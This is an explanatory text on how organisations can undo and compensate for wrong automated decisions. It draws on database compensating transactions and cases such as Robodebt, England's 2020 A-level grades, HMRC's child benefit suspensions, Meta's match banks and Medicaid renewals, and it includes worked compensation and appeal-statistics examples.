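The idea of a compensating action comes from database research. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. If a transaction fails halfway, the database restores the old values. It can do this because it controls all the data and keeps other users away from unfinished changes. But if a transaction takes hours, those users have to wait until it finishes.

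*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of smaller ones, called a saga. Other users can work with the data between the steps. If the saga cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the completed steps. Each step has its own compensating transaction, and the system runs these in reverse order, as *AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) explains. For example, if a travel website books a flight and a hotel but then cannot charge the customer's card, it cancels the hotel first and the flight second.

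The agency's treatment of C can be set out in the same way.

| Original step | Compensating step | Order of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the 400 a month | Restart the payments and pay the missing 1,200 | Third |
| 2. Raise a debt of 900 | Cancel the remaining 750 | Second |
| 3. Collect 150 of the debt | Refund the 150 | First |

The order of these steps matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. If the agency paid C the 1,200 while the debt was still on the ledger, its collection software might take 750 of it and leave her with 450. The agency should also suspend collection before taking any of these steps, or the software might take the 150 refund too.

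C's case differs from the travel booking because none of the original steps failed. The agency's systems did what the decision required, and someone found out only later that the decision was wrong. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) cover this situation in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, and also argue that a compensating transaction must always finish once it has started. So if C has closed her bank account and the refund bounces, the agency has to find another way to pay her.

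Heisterberg and colleagues tested what happens when the software that made the changes fails. They wrote a trip-booking program that called simulated outside services, including one for payment and one for a confirmation email. For each service, they either made it refuse the program's call or shut the program down in the middle of the call.

With a conventional saga, the instructions for undoing the bookings were part of the program. The program could cancel bookings after a refusal, but it could not take back an email it had sent. When the researchers shut the program down, it undid nothing, because the instructions were lost with it. Their system, AtomicFaaS, records every call outside the program before passing it on, and keeps the reply, which may contain a reservation number needed for the cancellation. AtomicFaaS left no unwanted effects after any of the failures they tested.

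A benefits agency can apply the same design by keeping a record, outside the fraud software, of each payment it stopped and each debt it raised. Otherwise, the agency could lose the information it needs to repay people if it scraps the software after a scandal. However, the test was favourable because every booking and payment in it could be successfully cancelled, whereas C's landlord may refuse to withdraw a late fee.

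### When other people have already acted on the decision

Compensation becomes harder once someone outside the organisation has relied on the decision. Korth and colleagues use the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. Because of the sale, the shop may already have ordered more stock and added the customer to a mailing list. A refund offsets the sale, but whether to cancel the order and remove the name are policy questions that the shop has to decide and the software cannot.

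The shop could try to undo everything that followed from the sale, but each of those actions may have led to others. Database researchers call this chain of reversals a cascading abort, and it can spread without limit. A compensating transaction instead leaves other people's actions in place and repairs what it can. Korth and colleagues judge the result by comparing it with a hypothetical history in which the other transactions took place but the mistaken one did not.

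That comparison works well for C's late-rent fee. Suppose her landlord charged her 60 because her rent was late. If her payments had continued, she would have paid the rent on time and owed no fee, so the agency should give her 60. A court assessing damages would make much the same comparison.

Restoring someone to the position they would have been in without the wrong decision works less well when two people want the same thing. If a wrongly rejected applicant would have got a job that has since gone to somebody else, giving it to her would mean dismissing a person who did nothing wrong, which would be a second injustice. The employer can instead offer her the next vacancy or pay her for the lost chance, though a lost chance is harder to value than a job she would certainly have got.

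#### England's A-level grades, 2020

In 2020, England cancelled its A-level exams, which largely decide university entry, because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted the grades they expected their students to get. An algorithm from Ofqual, the exam regulator, then adjusted those grades, lowering about 39% of them. Students received the results on 13 August, and universities began confirming and refusing places based on them.

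On 17 August, Ofqual reversed the grade reductions made by its algorithm. Students got the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. But in the four days since the first results, some courses had filled up and some students had accepted places elsewhere.

The government lifted its limit on student numbers, and a few days later lifted the limit on medical courses too. Universities agreed to honour the offers they had made wherever they could, and nobody proposed taking places away from the students who already had them. If a course was full, a student might have to take a place in 2021 or choose another course.

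More places were a better remedy than money for most students, but lecture halls, laboratories and hospital placements limit how many a university can add. A deferred place also delayed the student by a year and probably left fewer places for the next year's applicants. Letting students keep their higher algorithmic grades made the reversal easier to accept, but it also made the final grades more generous than either method alone would have produced.

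### What does the agency owe claimant C?

C's losses so far come to 1,410 in cash.

| Item | Cash owed to C |
|---|---|
| Three missed payments of 400 | 1,200 |
| Refund of the debt already collected | 150 |
| Late-rent fee | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,410** |

The agency must also cancel C's remaining debt of 750, but it does not add 750 to the total it pays her, because she never paid that amount. Deducting the 750 as if she really owed it would be a more likely and more harmful mistake. She would then receive only 660.

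#### Interest

C has also been without her money for some time. Suppose the missed payments were due on 1 January, 1 February and 1 March, and the agency repays them on 1 April. They are then three, two and one months late. For payments *aᵢ* that are each *tᵢ* months late, simple interest at a yearly rate *r* is

*I* = Σ *aᵢ* × *r* × *tᵢ* / 12.

At 8% a year, an invented rate, this gives 400 × 0.08 × (3 + 2 + 1) / 12 = 16. If the agency collected the 150 on 1 March, that adds another 1. The 17 would bring C's total to 1,427.

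This is fair if C would otherwise have kept the money in savings. But if she replaced each missed payment by borrowing at 40% a year, the loans cost her 80, and the agency should pay that instead of the 16. Paying both would compensate her twice for the same delay. The agency will know about the loans only if she tells it.

#### Distress and proof

Someone has to prove each loss before the agency can pay for it. The agency already has evidence of the 1,200 and the 150 in its payment records, so it should pay those without waiting for a claim. Only C can prove the late-rent fee. She would have to send the landlord's letter and perhaps show that she usually paid on time. That is reasonable for one fee, but less so for every overdraft charge and every meal she went without.

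Distress is harder still to prove, because often no document records it. A person can be seriously worried about a fraud accusation without seeing a doctor, and someone with no income is less likely to pay for medical evidence. In the EU, the GDPR allows compensation for non-material damage such as distress, but claimants must prove they suffered it.

An agency can compensate people for a wrong decision by asking for evidence of every loss, paying everyone a fixed sum, or letting people choose between the two. A fixed sum is quick, but it overpays some people and underpays others. Individual assessment is more exact, but it favours those who kept records and have the energy to make a claim. Australia and the UK have recently tried different versions of these approaches.

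### Robodebt, 2015 to 2026

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It spread each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over every fortnight, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Someone who earned $13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $500 in each fortnight of unemployment.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The remedy came in several stages over more than six years.

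| Stage | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | About A$1 billion | Debts not yet collected |
| Refunds | A$751 million | Money already collected |
| Settlement approved in June 2021 | A$112 million, including legal costs | Mostly interest |
| Settlement approved in June 2026 | A$475 million | Further financial loss, distress and illness |

The first two stages correspond to C's 750 and 150. They were the easiest because the government had records of who it had charged and how much each person had paid. It had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had collected, by the time it agreed to the first settlement.

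The A$112 million went to about 394,000 people, or less than A$285 each before legal costs. The total was about 15% of the money collected, which could plausibly cover a few years' interest but little more. People whose debts the government had claimed but never collected received nothing. The court considered the claims for distress weak because it doubted that the government had owed people a legal duty of care.

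A public inquiry then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. Two members of the group sought to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second one, which Justice Beach (2026) approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

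People's distress was as real in 2021 as in 2026, and the court had read many accounts of it, but their case became stronger because of evidence about the officials. So under similar law, someone like C, whose payments stopped because of an honest data error, might get her money back easily but find it very difficult to claim for distress.

#### Who had to prove what?

The second settlement lets most people choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those who lost money to a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. Justice Beach accepted that such a loss very likely caused at least some inconvenience and stress. People who had paid nothing, or no more than they turned out to owe, can get A$1,000 if they show financial loss or distress that qualifies for compensation.

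Individual assessment can bring much more, but requires evidence. Claimants can seek:

- further financial losses caused by the debt;
- up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that followed from a financial loss or physical harm;
- up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness;
- aggravated damages, which have no cap, and interest.

One member of the group objected that people must prove harm from a period when many could not afford medical help or keep good records. The fixed payment partly addresses this, since people without records still receive something. But a person who became seriously ill and never saw a doctor may have to accept A$1,750, while someone with the same illness and medical records could receive up to A$50,000.

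The settlement also covers close relatives and partners of people who died, if these survivors prove that the debt materially contributed to the death and that they developed a psychiatric illness. The dead person's estate can claim funeral costs. Justice Beach said no sum of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

People had to register for the second settlement, but not for the first. About 116,000 did, equal to 27% of the 433,000 with unlawful debts, and some of them may not qualify. Any compensation left at the end goes back to the government. The government already knew whose money it had taken, so it could have sent the fixed payment to all 381,000 of them automatically. At A$1,750 each, that would have cost about A$667 million, well over the agreed total.

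Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. Individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028, so a person with a false debt from 2015 might wait 13 years.

#### When compensation reduces other payments

A large compensation payment can reduce a person's benefits if those benefits depend on income. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services announced legislation to exempt the second settlement's payments from income tests, tax and the usual rules for recovering compensation. Recipients must still report changes in their bank balances and other assets, according to Services Australia, so the money could affect some people's benefits later.

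C's agency needs a similar rule. If 1,410 reaches her account in April, the agency's software might count it as new income and reduce her next payment, or flag her for fraud again. Back payments should carry a label showing which months they cover.

### Child benefit in the UK, from 2025

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 people because travel data suggested that they had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong. HMRC says that its staff made the decisions to suspend, so these were not automated decisions in the strict sense. But a data match identified the people, and HMRC suspended their payments at the start of the enquiry, before they could reply.

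The travel data included trips that people had booked and then cancelled. It also missed some return journeys, such as those of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by road from Dublin. In a 2024 trial, HMRC first checked its payroll tax records for signs that a person was still working in the UK. It dropped this check for the larger exercise because experienced staff were not available and it thought the check was too complicated for temporary staff.

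HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check at the end of October, after calls and press reports about wrongly suspended payments. By mid-November, it had automatically restored payments to 5,327 people. Others could confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents.

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave updated figures in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By 27 July, HMRC had found that about 14,400 of the people were eligible and 9,300 were not. It backdated payments to those who were eligible, so they eventually received the full amount.

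Many people waited a long time. HMRC had confirmed 10,800 people as eligible by the end of November, so about 3,600 of the eventual total waited until December or later. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office the average time it took to restore a payment. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so eight weeks without payment would leave it about £360 short.

HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. Those 51 were roughly one in 280 of the people it had found eligible by then. HMRC cited the low total as a sign of how claimants had experienced the process, but it also said that compensation mainly follows complaints. The total may be low partly because people who had just spent weeks collecting bank statements and letters from a school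 did not want to start another claim for such a small sum.

The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people suffered a loss. Paying all 14,400 the same £63 without asking for proof would have cost about £900,000, or 1.5% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved. Some of the money would have gone to people who had barely noticed the suspension, but HMRC would not have needed to assess thousands of small claims.

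### Holding effects back until a review is over

An organisation has less to undo if it waits before acting on a decision. Since March 2026, HMRC has written to people first and kept paying them for at least a month while they send evidence. If they do not reply, it suspends the payments and waits another month before deciding whether to end them.

Heisterberg and colleagues offer a useful way to choose which effects to hold back. Their system sorts actions into those it can reverse, those it can postpone, and those it can neither reverse nor postpone. It books a hotel immediately because it can cancel the booking later. It can't recall a confirmation email, but it doesn't need a reply to continue, so it sends the email only after everything else has succeeded.

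C's agency could treat its own actions in the same way. Sending her name to another agency's fraud list is hard to reverse, and C's agency can finish its work on her claim without the other agency's reply. It should therefore wait to send her name until she has had a chance to respond. Raising a debt on the ledger is easy to reverse and does her little harm if nobody collects it or writes to her about it. The agency can restart her payments after stopping them, but it cannot reverse an eviction that follows, so it should not treat stopping them as a harmless first step.

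#### Escrow and YouTube's Content ID

When two parties claim the same money, a third can hold it in escrow until it is clear who is right. YouTube does this with disputed advertising revenue under Content ID, its system for comparing uploaded videos with files that copyright owners supply. If the software finds a match, the copyright owner can take the video's advertising revenue.

If the uploader disputes the claim, YouTube holds the revenue separately and pays it to whoever wins. This covers revenue from the first day of the claim if the uploader files the dispute within five days. After that, it covers only revenue from the day of the dispute, and the copyright owner keeps what came before. Many videos earn most of their money soon after release, so a delay of a few days can cost the uploader a large share of it.

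Escrow works here because the video keeps earning money and both sides can usually wait for it. If the copyright owner blocks the video, there is no revenue to hold. Escrow would do little for C. If the agency put her 400 a month in a separate account, it could pay her promptly after the review, but she would have no money for rent in the meantime. For a person who depends on the money, suspending the decision has to mean continuing to pay.

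### What does waiting cost if the system was right?

Continuing to pay costs money, because some of the people flagged are not entitled to the benefit. Child benefit for two children is £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If HMRC had paid everyone that amount for one more month before suspending payments, the 9,300 ineligible people in its figures would have received roughly £1.8 million. That is 3% of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved, and it could have tried to recover some of the £1.8 million later.

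Over the same month, immediate suspension would withhold about £2.8 million from the 14,400 eligible people. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because eligible families get their money back later and are harmed by the delay, while money paid to someone who has moved abroad may never be recovered.

A simple formula takes account of this. Let *q* be the share of flagged people whom the system was right about, and *s* the share of any overpayment that the agency later recovers. Let *h* be the harm done by each pound that reaches an eligible person late. Waiting is then worthwhile if

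(1 − *q*) × *h* > *q* × (1 − *s*).

In HMRC's first large exercise, *q* was 0.39. If HMRC could recover half of any overpayments, waiting would be worthwhile if *h* was more than 0.39 × 0.5 / 0.61, or about 32p for each pound delayed. C's late-rent fee of 60 on 1,200 in missed payments is only 5p per pound, so by that measure suspending people immediately looks cheaper.

But the harm goes beyond a late-rent fee. The 32p also has to cover distress, hours spent collecting evidence, and the small chance of something much worse, such as losing a home. If one claimant in 100 lost 20,000 after missing 1,200 in payments, that alone would add about 17p per pound missed. HMRC also bore the cost of handling more than 22,500 calls about the exercise. And the formula gives a pound lost by the government the same weight as a pound lost by a family, although the government can bear the loss more easily.

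Better checks before letters are sent mean that fewer eligible people receive one, so a larger share of recipients are ineligible. If HMRC had checked its payroll tax records first, it could have left out the 5,327 people whose payments it later restored automatically. About half of those remaining would have been ineligible. Under the newer process, HMRC found the person ineligible in almost half of the first 650 completed cases, though it had also made other changes.

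At that rate, waiting costs more per person flagged, because more of those flagged are not entitled to the money. The agency can limit this cost by reviewing cases quickly, since paying someone for a month before a decision costs far less than paying them through a year-long queue. It can also act sooner where delay would be unusually expensive, for example if someone has claimed under several false names and is about to move the money abroad. It would need evidence of that particular risk, because a high fraud score like C's could come from a wage entered twice.

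## How are other people affected by the same error found?

Clearing claimant C does not help anyone else whose wages the income feed counted twice. If an organisation knows the cause of an error, as C's agency does, it can start a look-back review after a single override. If it doesn't know the cause, a run of successful appeals may be the first sign that something is wrong, but somebody has to act on it.

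### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground. Meta removed it in January 2022. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains what went wrong. Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding.

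A human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a match bank for criminal organisations. Some of Meta's banks check only new uploads, but others also scan existing posts, which is how the software could find an old comment with three views. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, so the safeguard evidently failed.

The software also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies.

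Meta's alert for this situation reached an engineering team at about the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for judging the image.

The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal to Meta. The reviewer no longer linked the cartoon to criminal organisations but wrongly decided that it broke the rules on inciting violence. This was probably one of only five appeals that failed. The 210 users who won had no decision left to appeal to the Board, so without this second mistake the image might have stayed in the bank much longer.

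After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the comment. It also reversed all the remaining removals of the image, along with any resulting strikes and account restrictions. Meta worked out how many removals there had been but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 215 people who appealed were most of those affected or a small fraction.

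The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, told the Board that Meta had published little about its banks (CDT, 2022). CDT thought this bank was probably Meta's own, but it could not tell whether Meta kept such banks separate from a fingerprint database it shares with other companies. If a wrong fingerprint enters a shared database, the look-back review has to cover those companies' removals too.

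### How Meta changed its match banks

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes several remedies, which Meta was introducing at different speeds in different banks:

- An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses automatic action on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, provided that they make up a reasonable share of all the appeals. Reviewers then look at the items again.
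- An "ignore" bank holds items that the software should leave alone. Staff move a wrongly banked item there so that the software does not remove it again.
- A "hygiene sweep" uses appeals data to look for patterns in what causes wrong matches. Meta was still in the early stages of testing this.

In some established banks, staff already removed items with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours. Meta said it could not apply one solution to every bank because no single team runs them all.

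The Board made three recommendations, which are not binding.

| What the Board asked Meta to do | Latest status | What Meta has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked items that attract many successful appeals | Complete, according to Meta, in November 2023 | The appeal rates that trigger a reassessment |
| Limit the time it takes to remove a wrong item after flagging it | Complete, according to Meta, in its report for the second half of 2025 | The time limit, and how often Meta meets it |
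| Publish error rates for each content policy | Declined, with no further updates | The error rates |

"Complete" is Meta's own assessment. For the first recommendation, the Board wanted Meta to give it the trigger rates and to confirm publicly that reassessment was active in every bank that targets violating content. Meta's 2023 update does neither, and instead describes a new working group that advises the teams running the banks and is still refining the rules for reassessment. The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* says only that Meta "has been refining" this part of its system.

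Meta made a more substantial change after the second recommendation. If the software finds an unusually high number of matches for a banked item, Meta now pauses enforcement against that item so that staff can review it. If they miss the target time, enforcement against it stops permanently. This update is in the report that Turner (2026) introduced in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

In 2022, the removals continued because nobody dealt with the alert, but under the new rule they would stop if nobody did. However, copies of a dangerous video can also spread quickly, and if the review were late, the matching system would be unable to remove them. The trigger works even if nobody appeals, but it may miss a wrongly banked image that only a few people have shared.

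Meta declined to publish error rates because a later step may correct a bank's mistake, so the rate for a single bank could mislead. This is a fair point about how to present the figures, but in the cartoon case the later step was an appeal, which helped only the people who filed one. Meta could publish the errors together with the share it corrected without an appeal.

### When should successful appeals trigger a look-back review?

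An organisation that doesn't know of any error can compare the success rate of appeals about one item with its normal rate. Suppose 30% of appeals normally succeed. If an item is ordinary and the appeals are independent, the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* appeals is

P(X ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* appeals out of *n*. For nine or more successes in ten appeals, this gives

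10 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7 + 0.3¹⁰ = 0.00014,

or about 1.4 in 10,000. A large platform would still see this happen by luck. Among 100,000 ordinary items with ten appeals each, about 14 would reach nine successes, but checking 14 items again costs very little.

The table shows how many successes would make the chance smaller than 1 in 1,000.

| Appeals decided | Successes needed | Chance for an ordinary item |
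|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.3 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 14 | 2.6 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 26 | 9.3 in 10,000 |

Testing at fixed points like these is best, because testing after every appeal creates many more opportunities for a false alarm by chance. An organisation that tested at all four points would get false alarms for at most about 2 in every 1,000 ordinary items.

This test would almost certainly have caught the cartoon after ten appeals. If its 215 appeals came in random order, there was a 98% chance that at least nine of the first ten succeeded.

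Even five successes out of five do not meet the standard of 1 in 1,000, so the test cannot work with fewer than six appeals. But a reviewer needs only a few minutes to look at an image, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. Suppose one banked image in 100 is a mistake, and appeals succeed 90% of the time for mistaken images and 30% of the time for the others. After three successes in three appeals, the chance that the image is a mistake is

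0.01 × 0.9³ / (0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.3³) = 0.21.

A one-in-five chance justifies a second look, but not restoring every copy. The organisation could therefore ask for a second look after three successful appeals and pause the match automatically once the appeals pass the stricter test. If the reviewer confirms the mistake at either stage, the look-back review should start.

To find other people affected by the same error, a benefits agency can group its overrides by the cause the caseworker recorded, such as a data feed or a version of the model. This only works if caseworkers give a reason, since a file that just says "overturned" can't be matched with others.

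#### Appeals about one item are not independent

The calculation treats the ten appeals as independent, but the reviewers are looking at the same image under the same rule, so if one of them thinks it is harmless, the others probably will too. One person may also decide several of the appeals. In the extreme case, a single reviewer decides once and repeats that decision ten times, and the chance that an ordinary item wins all ten appeals is then 30%.

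Nine successes in ten are therefore a good reason to check the image but do not prove that it is harmless. Staff can get better evidence by showing the image to two or three people who don't know the earlier results.

This lack of independence can also hide an error. Meta's banks can give reviewers guidance on the banked item they are reviewing. If that guidance wrongly links an image to a criminal organisation, reviewers may reject every appeal, and the low rate of successful appeals will make the bank look accurate.

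#### People who never appeal

Counting appeals also misses errors that few people challenge. Only about 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 appealed. At a 4% appeal rate, an error that affects 150 people produces six appeals on average. Some people don't notice a decision, as could easily happen when it concerns a comment from 16 months ago, and others give up or assume the organisation must be right. Benefit claimants who are ill or struggle to read official letters may be less likely to appeal and more badly harmed.

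An organisation can find some of these errors by checking a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. If 5% of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong decision. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is useful for finding common errors, but staff usually need to know the cause of a rare error to find everyone it affected.

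### Finding everyone whose wages were counted twice

C's caseworker knows the cause, so the agency can use its lineage records to list every decision that relied on the income feed. It then has to work out which of them the error changed:

1. Describe the error in a form that software can search for. Here it is two wage entries for the same person, employer, month and amount.
2. Search the inputs as they stood when the software made each decision.
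3. Separate the duplicates from genuine second payments, for example by comparing the feed's reference numbers or asking the employer.
4. Recalculate each score without the duplicate, using the version of the model that was in use at the time.

The duplicate decided the outcome for anyone who scored above 0.80 with it and 0.80 or less without it.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

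| Group | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Scored using data from the feed | 40,000 |
| Have two matching wage entries | 2,000 |
| Have a true duplicate | 1,700 |
| Had a true duplicate and lost payments over suspected fraud | 150 |
| Would have scored 0.80 or less without the duplicate | 120 |

Suppose only nine of the 150 asked for a review, and six of those lost because the caseworker did not spot the duplicate. The agency should include those six in the look-back review, even though it has already told them the decision was right.

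The other 1,550 people with duplicated wages never lost payments over suspected fraud, but some may still have lost money. If the agency also uses wages to set benefit amounts, it has been paying them too little. A search limited to fraud decisions would miss these people, so it is better to search for the duplicated wages and then check everything the agency used those wages for.

The search may also find people who gained from the error, perhaps because the duplicate lifted them over the minimum earnings for another payment. The agency should decide in advance whether to ask for that money back. The argument for letting them keep it is strong if they did nothing wrong, just as students in England kept the higher of their two grades in 2020.

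### Medicaid renewals, 2023

In 2023, after the COVID-19 public health emergency ended, US states were checking whether people on Medicaid still qualified. A state must first try to renew each person's coverage automatically, using information it already has. Kozminski (2023), in *29 States, D.C. Violate Medicaid Renewal Requirements*, explains that some states' systems did this for whole households, ignoring the different income limits for different members. A child could therefore lose coverage because the system could not renew a parent, even if the state's information showed that the child still qualified.

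The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, wrote to the states on 30 August. CMS (2023) told them to find out whether they had this problem and, if so, to:

- pause terminations on procedural grounds, such as an unreturned form, for the people affected;
- restore coverage for everyone affected;
- adopt an approved temporary measure to prevent more wrongful terminations;
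- fix their systems.

States that did not comply risked losing extra federal funding or paying fines, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023).

The pause was essential because repairs would be slow. Kozminski reports that a CMS official said they might take several months. Without a pause, a state could restore a child's coverage in September and end it again at the next renewal.

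Three weeks after the letter, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. The problem affected Washington, D.C., and 29 states. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that it had affected more than 100,000 people, and New York estimated more than 50,000, according to *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers.

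This was far faster than waiting for half a million appeals. But the total came from the states' preliminary estimates, and HFMA's account indicates that some states were still restoring coverage. The total is therefore better evidence of how many people the states had identified than of how many had regained coverage. CBS News' *Qualify for Medicaid?* reports that CMS had no breakdown of how many were children, although it said the number was significant. A later audit would need to check a sample of individual records in each state, including when coverage resumed and whether it lasted.

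The review also covered only one cause. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) points out that the total left out Texas, where automatic renewals were barely happening. Texas had already ended coverage for between 500,000 and 750,000 children. Some no longer qualified, but others probably lost coverage because the state ran no automatic check, and a search for household-level renewals would not find them.

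### Should the organisation correct everyone automatically?

CMS required the states to restore coverage for everyone affected, even if the states had not yet confirmed that each person qualified. Some of these people, such as parents whose income had risen, probably did not qualify. The states could check them individually later, but in the meantime some months of coverage would go to people who were not entitled to it.

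Reviewing everyone first would have left eligible children uninsured while they waited. If each case had taken half an hour, Pennsylvania's 100,000 cases would have taken 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 28 people. The state would have had to find those staff while also checking everyone else's coverage.

C's agency has an even stronger case for automatic correction. With the correct figures, its own model would not have stopped payments to the 120 people in the table, so reviewing each file again would mainly add delay. The duplicate did not decide the outcome for the 30 whose scores stay above 0.80, so a caseworker should review each of their cases. The agency can pay those 30 people in the meantime.

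Automatic correction works less well if the right answer depends on context. The Oversight Board's June 2025 decision *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* concerns three Instagram posts, two of which contained the same rune. The Board agreed that Meta should remove the post that combined the rune with a swastika and a slogan used by white supremacists, and leave up the one that presented it neutrally in a drawing with a literary quotation. If appeals showed that Meta was wrongly removing many posts with that rune, restoring every removed post with that rune would also bring back posts that should stay down.

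The Board asked Meta to build a system to flag symbols that lead to many wrong removals. Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that its existing system already does this for symbols in its match banks. Staff can learn from a flag that a symbol needs attention, but somebody still has to judge the posts. If there are too many posts to judge, reviewers can start with those that led to suspended accounts.

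Whichever method the organisation chooses, it has to tell people what it has corrected. CMS's instructions required states to notify those whose coverage they restored, and the Georgetown centre also called for widespread publicity. A parent who still believes a child is uninsured may put off a visit to the doctor even after the state has restored coverage.

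## How should the system be changed so that it does not repeat the error?

A look-back review corrects past decisions, but the income feed could count someone's wages twice again next month. The agency can repair the feed or change a later stage of the system so that a duplicated wage no longer stops anyone's payments. The table lists the main options. Two of them change a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output.

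| Fix | How it works | How fast it acts | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | The supplier corrects the feed, or a check at import removes duplicates | Days for a check, often months for a supplier's repair | A check that is too broad also deletes genuine payments |
| Rule | Staff rewrite a condition in the software | Days, including testing | Cases that the old wording handled correctly |
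| Threshold | Staff change the score at which the software acts | Minutes | Correct decisions close to the old threshold |
| Exception list | The software skips listed people, items or facts | Minutes | Real problems among the listed cases go unnoticed |
| Retraining | Staff correct the examples and train the model again | Days to months | Potentially any case, since all the weights can change |
| Editing weights | A program alters selected weights to change one answer | Usually minutes | Unrelated answers, especially after many edits |
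| Stored instruction | The software adds a written rule to the text a language model reads | From the next session | Other instructions that conflict with it |
| Earlier version | Staff put back the software or model they used before | Minutes, if they kept it | Every improvement made since then |
| Withdrawal | Staff switch the system off | Minutes | The system's correct decisions stop too |

Many quick fixes affect a lot of cases at once, so they suit an emergency better than permanent use. On the first day, C's agency could set the software not to stop payments on any claim with two matching wage entries. The agency could add a check at import within a week or so, then remove the emergency exception without waiting for the supplier.

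### Raising the threshold or removing the duplicate

C scored 0.83, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would free her. It would also free everyone else who scores between 0.80 and 0.85. Suppose the software was wrong about 300 of these people and right about 700.

Removing the duplicates affects a different group. The look-back review found 120 people whom the software flagged only because of a duplicated wage. If 80 of them scored between 0.80 and 0.85 and the other 40 scored higher, the two fixes compare as follows.

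| People released | Threshold of 0.85 | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged because of a duplicate | 80 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged for another reason | 220 | 0 |
| Rightly flagged | 700 | 0 |

The higher threshold helps more innocent people overall, but it misses a third of those affected by the actual error and releases 700 people who were rightly flagged. If everyone in the band receives 400 a month, 120,000 a month goes to people who are entitled to it and 280,000 to people who are not. On those figures, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if withholding money from an entitled person does at least 2.3 times as much harm as paying the same amount to someone who is not entitled to it.

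The agency might still decide that 0.80 is too low, since three in ten people just above it are innocent. But it should decide how many mistakes to accept using figures for everyone in the band. A higher threshold also leaves the false wages in C's file, where they could still reduce her benefit or push her score above 0.85 when the model next changes.

### Faulty alert rules in hospitals

Hospitals have studied how to find faulty rules from the overrides those rules cause. Their software alerts clinicians when, for example, a prescription looks dangerous. These alerts are advice rather than automated decisions, but clinicians can override them and can often type a reason.

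In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) used these reasons to look for faults in alert rules at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules fired at least once, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. One reviewer read up to 50 comments on each of these and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then assessed the findings.

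Sixty-two rules were classed as broken, meaning that each had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it should not have. Another 13 did not account for something important in a patient's record. Together these made up 27% of all rules in use, and the true share may be higher because nobody checked the rules with few comments.

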